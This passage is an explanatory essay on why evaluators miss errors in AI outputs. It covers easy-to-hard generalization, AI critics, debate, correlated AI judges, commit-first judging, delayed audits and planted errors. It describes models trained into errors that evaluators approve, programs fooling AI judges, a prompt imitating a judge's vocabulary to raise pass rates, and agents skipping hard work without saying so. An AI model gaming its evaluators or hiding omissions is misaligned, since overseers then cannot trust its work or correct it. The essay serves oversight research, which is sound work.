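In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to improve on the weak result for preferences. They first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences, and recovered at most 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%. However, the agents could have their predictions scored against the correct labels as often as they liked, which is impossible for errors that nobody can detect. The agents' best idea also worked for maths and code, but another failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on a production model, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

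### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers could also avoid evaluators' mistakes by training only on questions that people can judge reliably, in the hope that the model applies what it learns to the rest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on school science, university science, trivia and arithmetic. They trained some models on easy questions and others on hard ones, then tested both on hard questions. The models trained on easy questions usually improved 70% to 100% as much as those trained on hard ones, in some cases with only ten examples.

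Training on easy questions even worked better than training on hard ones when the hard labels were unreliable enough. On the university science questions, this happened once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Easy training helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. For university questions, training on eighth-grade questions delivered 74% of the improvement, while training on third-grade questions delivered 57%.

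Hase and colleagues think that the examples mostly drew out knowledge the models already had. They also caution that the models may have seen the test questions before, and that people had answered all of them reliably. The results might be different for an unsolved scientific question.

The results for chess were less encouraging. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles, the models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty. Training on one level helped most at neighbouring levels and sometimes made the model worse at distant ones.

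Kordi and colleagues disagree with Hase and colleagues partly about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues measured what is hard for models and found that it has little to do with what people find hard. Difficulty for people matters more for hidden errors, since people are the evaluators. The older study, by Hase and colleagues, is more relevant in this respect, although an answer may be easy to check even when the question is hard.

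The form of the task also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on small problems helped with larger ones presented in the same way, but had almost no benefit, and sometimes did harm, when the same procedure was presented in a different form. If hidden errors tend to occur in unfamiliar kinds of work, what a model learns from familiar work may not carry over.

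*MetaLint* (2025), the software study closest to the question, trained small models to find breaches of coding guidelines. The training examples were breaches that an automatic tool can detect easily, but after preference-based training the models were also better at finding harder breaches that people had selected by hand. This supports the idea of a shared cause, although spotting a problem in someone else's code is different from not creating it.

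These studies mostly used easy, correctly labeled examples with no misleading features. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) added distractions. In one test, a model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to an arithmetic problem, while a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. In another, it judged whether political statements were true. Methods that learned from easy examples, or without labels, did worse when some other feature was more prominent to the model than the truth. For the political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning instead of factual accuracy. No method was reliable, and combining them helped only partly. If the easy examples don't separate what is true from what people like to hear, a model may learn either.

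### What the experiments leave out

Burns and colleagues trained models to imitate labels and measured how accurate they became. They did not use the resulting reward models for reinforcement learning, which could lead to the kind of over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and the reward model mistakes 5% of its wrong answers for excellent ones. A single attempt is unlikely to benefit from this mistake, but if the developers generate 50 attempts and keep the one with the highest reward, they have a 92% chance of choosing a wrong answer that was rated excellent. A reward model can therefore be more accurate than the people who trained it and still lead to more hidden errors.

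Average accuracy also doesn't show which errors the student has corrected. If a supervisor gets 80 of 100 answers right and its student gets 90, the student may have corrected ten careless slips and kept every mistake that comes from the supervisor's blind spots. Burns and colleagues measured how often students copied their supervisors' mistakes, but those supervisors were small models, whose mistakes may not resemble people's.

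Developers could test whether training removes these errors from a particular system by repeating the strict count of unfiltered answers described earlier, using the same prompts at several points in training. They would count only errors that most of a group of ordinary evaluators miss under their usual time limits, since a single evaluator may miss an error through carelessness. If 5% of answers contain such an error at the start, checking about 900 answers at each point would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%.

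If the number of errors evaluators can't see fell during training, that would mean the model's better habits had spread to work they couldn't judge. If that number stayed level while visible errors fell, training would have removed only errors evaluators could see. The remaining errors would be harder to find on average, but no more numerous. If the number rose, that would mean the model had learned to produce errors that people approve.

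## Do stronger evaluators remove the effect or move it?

Developers can make errors easier to detect by giving evaluators more time, better tools or help from AI. In the earlier filtering example, one review left 30.5 errors with a mean latency of 109 days. If an AI assistant raises the detectability of the subtle errors from 0.5 to 0.9 but leaves the hidden ones at 0.05, only 18.5 errors get through, but their mean latency rises to 160 days. If the assistant instead raises only the detectability of the hidden errors, to 0.5, 26 errors get through and their mean latency falls to 75 days. Fewer errors get through in both cases, but whether the remaining ones surface later on average depends on which errors the assistant helps people find.

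The numbers change again if developers train a model against the improved check. On the hard task described earlier, 20% of the starting model's answers contained a hidden error. Suppose the assistant exposes three-quarters of these errors and misses the rest, and evaluators approve answers with exposed errors 20% of the time instead of 90%. With the same formula and β = 0.2, 1,000 answers divide as follows.

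| | Starting model | Trained on unaided judgments | Trained on assisted judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 107 | 272 |
| Obvious error | 780 | 60 | 151 |
| Hidden error the assistant exposes | 150 | 625 | 48 |
| Hidden error the assistant misses | 50 | 208 | 529 |

The assistant more than doubles the number of correct answers and cuts hidden errors from 833 to 577. But the number of errors it misses rises from 208 to 529, because training makes the model more likely to give answers that still earn approval. On the routine task, the same assistant cuts total errors from 120 to 41 per 1,000 answers, and the number it misses hardly changes, from 29 to 31. Better evaluation therefore mostly removes errors when the model can do the task, but shifts many of them to kinds the evaluator misses when the model can't.

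### What AI critics help people find

A *critic* is a model that reads an answer and describes its faults to the evaluator. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained critics at OpenAI on summaries of short texts. People found about 50% more flaws with a critic's help. When the researchers had people write misleading summaries, evaluators with a critic also found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising their own work. However, the models could apparently recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain the flaw, so their critiques couldn't help an evaluator find it. This gap didn't clearly shrink as the models grew.

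McAleese, Pokorny et al. (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and trained a critic on people's ratings of its reviews. The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each program. They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person who reviewed the answer with its help substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without a critic, a second annotator did so in only 6%. The gap may exaggerate the critic's influence on people, because the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had already flagged as suspect.

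Critics also report bugs that don't exist, and those that did this more often also caught more real bugs. Contractors working with a critic wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the assisted judgments to see whether it made fewer errors. They assumed it would, but warned that critics might introduce consistent biases, which could make training worse.

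Newer studies give some reason for that concern. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks relevant to AI safety. With the forms of AI assistance tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. To see how both can happen, suppose an AI system judges 85 of 100 answers correctly. An unaided evaluator judges 70 correctly, including 8 of the 15 that the AI gets wrong. With the AI's help, the same evaluator judges 84 correctly but only 2 of those 15, and so is more accurate overall but now shares most of the AI's errors.

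People may also check less carefully when they trust the producer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs when the reviewer overrated the system drafting them, and in none when it didn't. The overrating led the reviewer to examine less, though it was no more lenient about what it did examine. If training removes most visible errors, human reviewers could come to overrate a model in the same way.

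Even when reviewers notice an error, their verdict may not change. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% when the AI was right. AI reviewers can do the same. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong code changes, though it had named the defect in 16 of them. A developer who trains only on the verdicts would reward all 28 changes.

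In software, assistance may help least with the most serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues, but no more serious ones, and saved no time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose them.

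Several critics together can find many more errors than one alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from the papers. An omission leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong, so a reviewer has to know what should be there. Greenblatt noticed a similar problem with agents that skipped the difficult parts of a project and didn't mention it. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the systems could also have reported many errors that weren't there.

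### Can debate help a weaker judge?

In a debate, AI systems argue for and against an answer, and a judge decides. The hope is that judges can recognise errors they couldn't find alone when an opponent points them out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). On related subtopics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence that the benefit carried over.

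The same paper found no such improvement in weaker AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate, but it studied a different question, whether debate helps a weaker judge label a stronger model's answers for training. It also cites research on four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength between overseer and system. In all four games, success became less likely as the system under review grew stronger. Debate therefore makes errors easier to detect, but developers can't assume that detection will improve as fast as the models they train.

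### When judges share blind spots

As with repeated human review, adding judges helps only if they miss different errors. Litvak's systems missed somewhat different errors, which is why combining them helped.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. In its simplest form, their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

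where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 92%, their similarity is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.56. The full version also takes into account how confident the models are and whether they give the same wrong answer.

Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. These are correlations from multiple-choice questions, and all the models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not have continued.

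Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine AI judges are worth about two independent ones. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel as a whole was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Human annotators shared fewer mistakes, but the comparison favours them because a human majority set the correct answers.

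Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain what happens when developers optimize against the average score of such a panel:

1. Divide each judge's error on an answer into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that belongs to that judge alone.
2. Average the scores of J judges. The individual parts tend to cancel, but the shared part stays the same size, because the average of identical errors is that error. The variance of the panel's error is therefore Var(c) + Var(u) / J.
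3. Generate K answers and keep the one with the highest average score. This favours answers that all the judges overrate. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the winner's score will exceed its true quality by at most √(2 × variance × ln K) on average.

Suppose Var(c) is 1, Var(u) is 4, and the developers choose among 32 answers. The limit on the overestimate is 5.9 points with one judge, 2.9 with 16, and 2.6 with unlimited judges. If the developers choose among 1,000 answers, the limit with unlimited judges rises to 3.7. As with the supervisors that Li and Cai studied, disagreement between the judges doesn't show how large the shared part is, so estimating it requires outside evidence.

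Afrin and Shihab also had five judges score answers to 120 maths problems, with 32 answers to each from a weak model. Averaging the five judges' scores selected a correct answer about three percentage points more often than using one judge. But the panel chose a correct answer for only 12 of the 44 problems that had at least one among the candidates. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the simple average.

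A judge may also have the same blind spots as the model it evaluates. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by planting faults in good answers, such as deleting an essential detail. They asked models to improve the answers, with and without a user's comment about the fault. They then selected cases where a small model had repaired the fault only with the comment, and asked a larger model to choose between the small model's two attempts. The larger model chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault without the comment, but 72.2% when it needed the comment too. It was worse at judging repairs it couldn't make without the comment, although still much better than chance.

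In real conversations, a stronger judge did worse, preferring the repaired answer in only 34% to 54% of cases, depending on which model made the repair. This result is much less certain, because the automatic labels for which answers were repaired agreed only weakly with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

More judges can't replace a practical test when they all reason from the same mistaken belief. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents that all agreed there was a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though some had been instructed to argue against it. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

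### A judge that answers first

If a judge sees an answer before thinking about the problem, a plausible explanation may mislead it. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, studied a defence in which the judge solves the problem first and accepts only answers that match its own.

Gozel had Claude Sonnet 5 write eight programs in each of twelve rounds, and kept the two highest-scoring programs as the starting point for each new round. Half the score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel checked whether the programs were correct using a separate set of *held-out* tests, which the search never used. A program counted as fooling the evaluation if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a held-out test.

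| Task | Programs that fooled the ordinary judge, out of 96 in each run | Programs that fooled the judge that answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging number intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the interval task, the winning program merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The ordinary judge identified the line that caused this, described what it did and praised it. When the judge had to write its own solution first, it no longer accepted the error.

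In the duration task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed text, so making the judge answer first rewarded programs that repeated its mistake. In one run, the final programs scored exactly the same on the held-out tests as the judge's solution, while the evaluation rated them almost perfect.

Gozel then tested whether the judges could solve the tasks. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three. Haiku was also much harder to fool when it judged that task without answering first, accepting only 4 of 96 faulty programs. Neither model solved the duration task. Developers who have reliable tests for a task can therefore check in advance whether this defence is likely to work. The experiment was very small, and two further tasks were too easy to be informative. Since Opus usually failed the interval task,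 another run might have started from a wrong solution and gone as badly as the duration task.

### Why some checks should stay out of training

The held-out tests exposed both failures because the search could not select for programs that passed them by mistake. Suppose a model writes 1,000 wrong programs, and two test suites each miss 5% of them, independently of each other. If the developers keep only programs that pass suite A, 50 wrong ones remain. Running suite A again would catch none of these, but suite B would catch about 47. If the developers discard those too, two or three wrong programs remain that neither suite can detect. Filtering with suite B improves the work, but the developers then need another check to measure it.

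Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the AI judge's preferred vocabulary. A separate measure of whether the system identified defects correctly did not improve.

Keeping a check out of training doesn't make it detect more errors. If suite B shares most of suite A's blind spots, it will miss most of the same faulty programs even if nobody has ever optimized against it. Developers can also make a check less reliable without training on it. If they train ten versions of a model and release the one with the best audit result, that result will be somewhat too favourable because they used it to select the model. They would need a fresh sample to measure the version they chose.

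One suitable check is a delayed audit. The developers draw a random sample of accepted outputs and wait, perhaps three months. Experts who don't know the original verdicts then examine the sample without a time limit, using anything learned since. They have the same advantage as evaluators giving hindsight feedback, but the developers use their findings only for measurement. Because the sample is random, its error rate estimates the rate for all accepted outputs. Comparing the errors with users' reports also shows what share nobody had discovered by then.

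If the experts find no errors in n outputs, the developers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when p is about 3/n. In *Counting the Bandages*, 140 briefs without an error gave an upper bound of 2.1%. That bound is too low, because the briefs came from only 20 packets of material and so weren't fully independent. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean audits. Experts therefore have to check many outputs when errors are rare, and audits can't count errors that the experts would also miss.

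### Estimating escaped errors from planted ones

Planted errors are a cheaper check. Someone inserts errors into the work before review and counts how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 70 of 100 planted errors and also find 140 real ones. If real errors are as easy to detect as planted ones, the 140 are 70% of the total, which must be 200. The number of escaped errors is therefore 60. In general,

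escaped errors = real errors found × (1 − d) / d

where d is the detectability of the real errors. If real errors are harder to spot and d is only 0.35, the total is 400 and 260 errors have escaped. Halving the detectability more than quadruples the number of escaped errors, but the planted errors would still suggest 60.

Planted errors can be harder or easier to detect than real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble spotting inserted bugs than bugs that annotators had caught in ordinary work, but that comparison leaves out the real bugs that annotators missed. *Counting the Bandages* cites research in which planted defects made detection look better than it was. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on how much specialised knowledge a bug required.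 The choice of planted errors can therefore largely determine the result.

Optimization makes the estimate worse, because training changes the model's real errors but not the planted ones. On the hard task, evaluators noticed 74% of the starting model's errors. If the planted errors resemble those, evaluators will catch 74% of them before and after training. But after the model is trained on unaided judgments, evaluators reject only 137 of its 893 wrong answers. Assuming a 74% catch rate, one would estimate about 185 errors in total, 48 of them missed, but evaluators actually missed 756.

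Developers can reduce this problem by using delayed audits to choose which errors to plant. An error that experts find in the current model's accepted work has already got past the evaluators once, so planting similar errors is a more realistic test than inventing some. Developers should also keep the planted errors out of training data. Litvak published his so that other researchers could build on them, but a system trained on them might learn to recognise those errors without getting better at finding others. Only audits and records of use can show how long real errors take to surface, because whoever plants an error already knows where it is.
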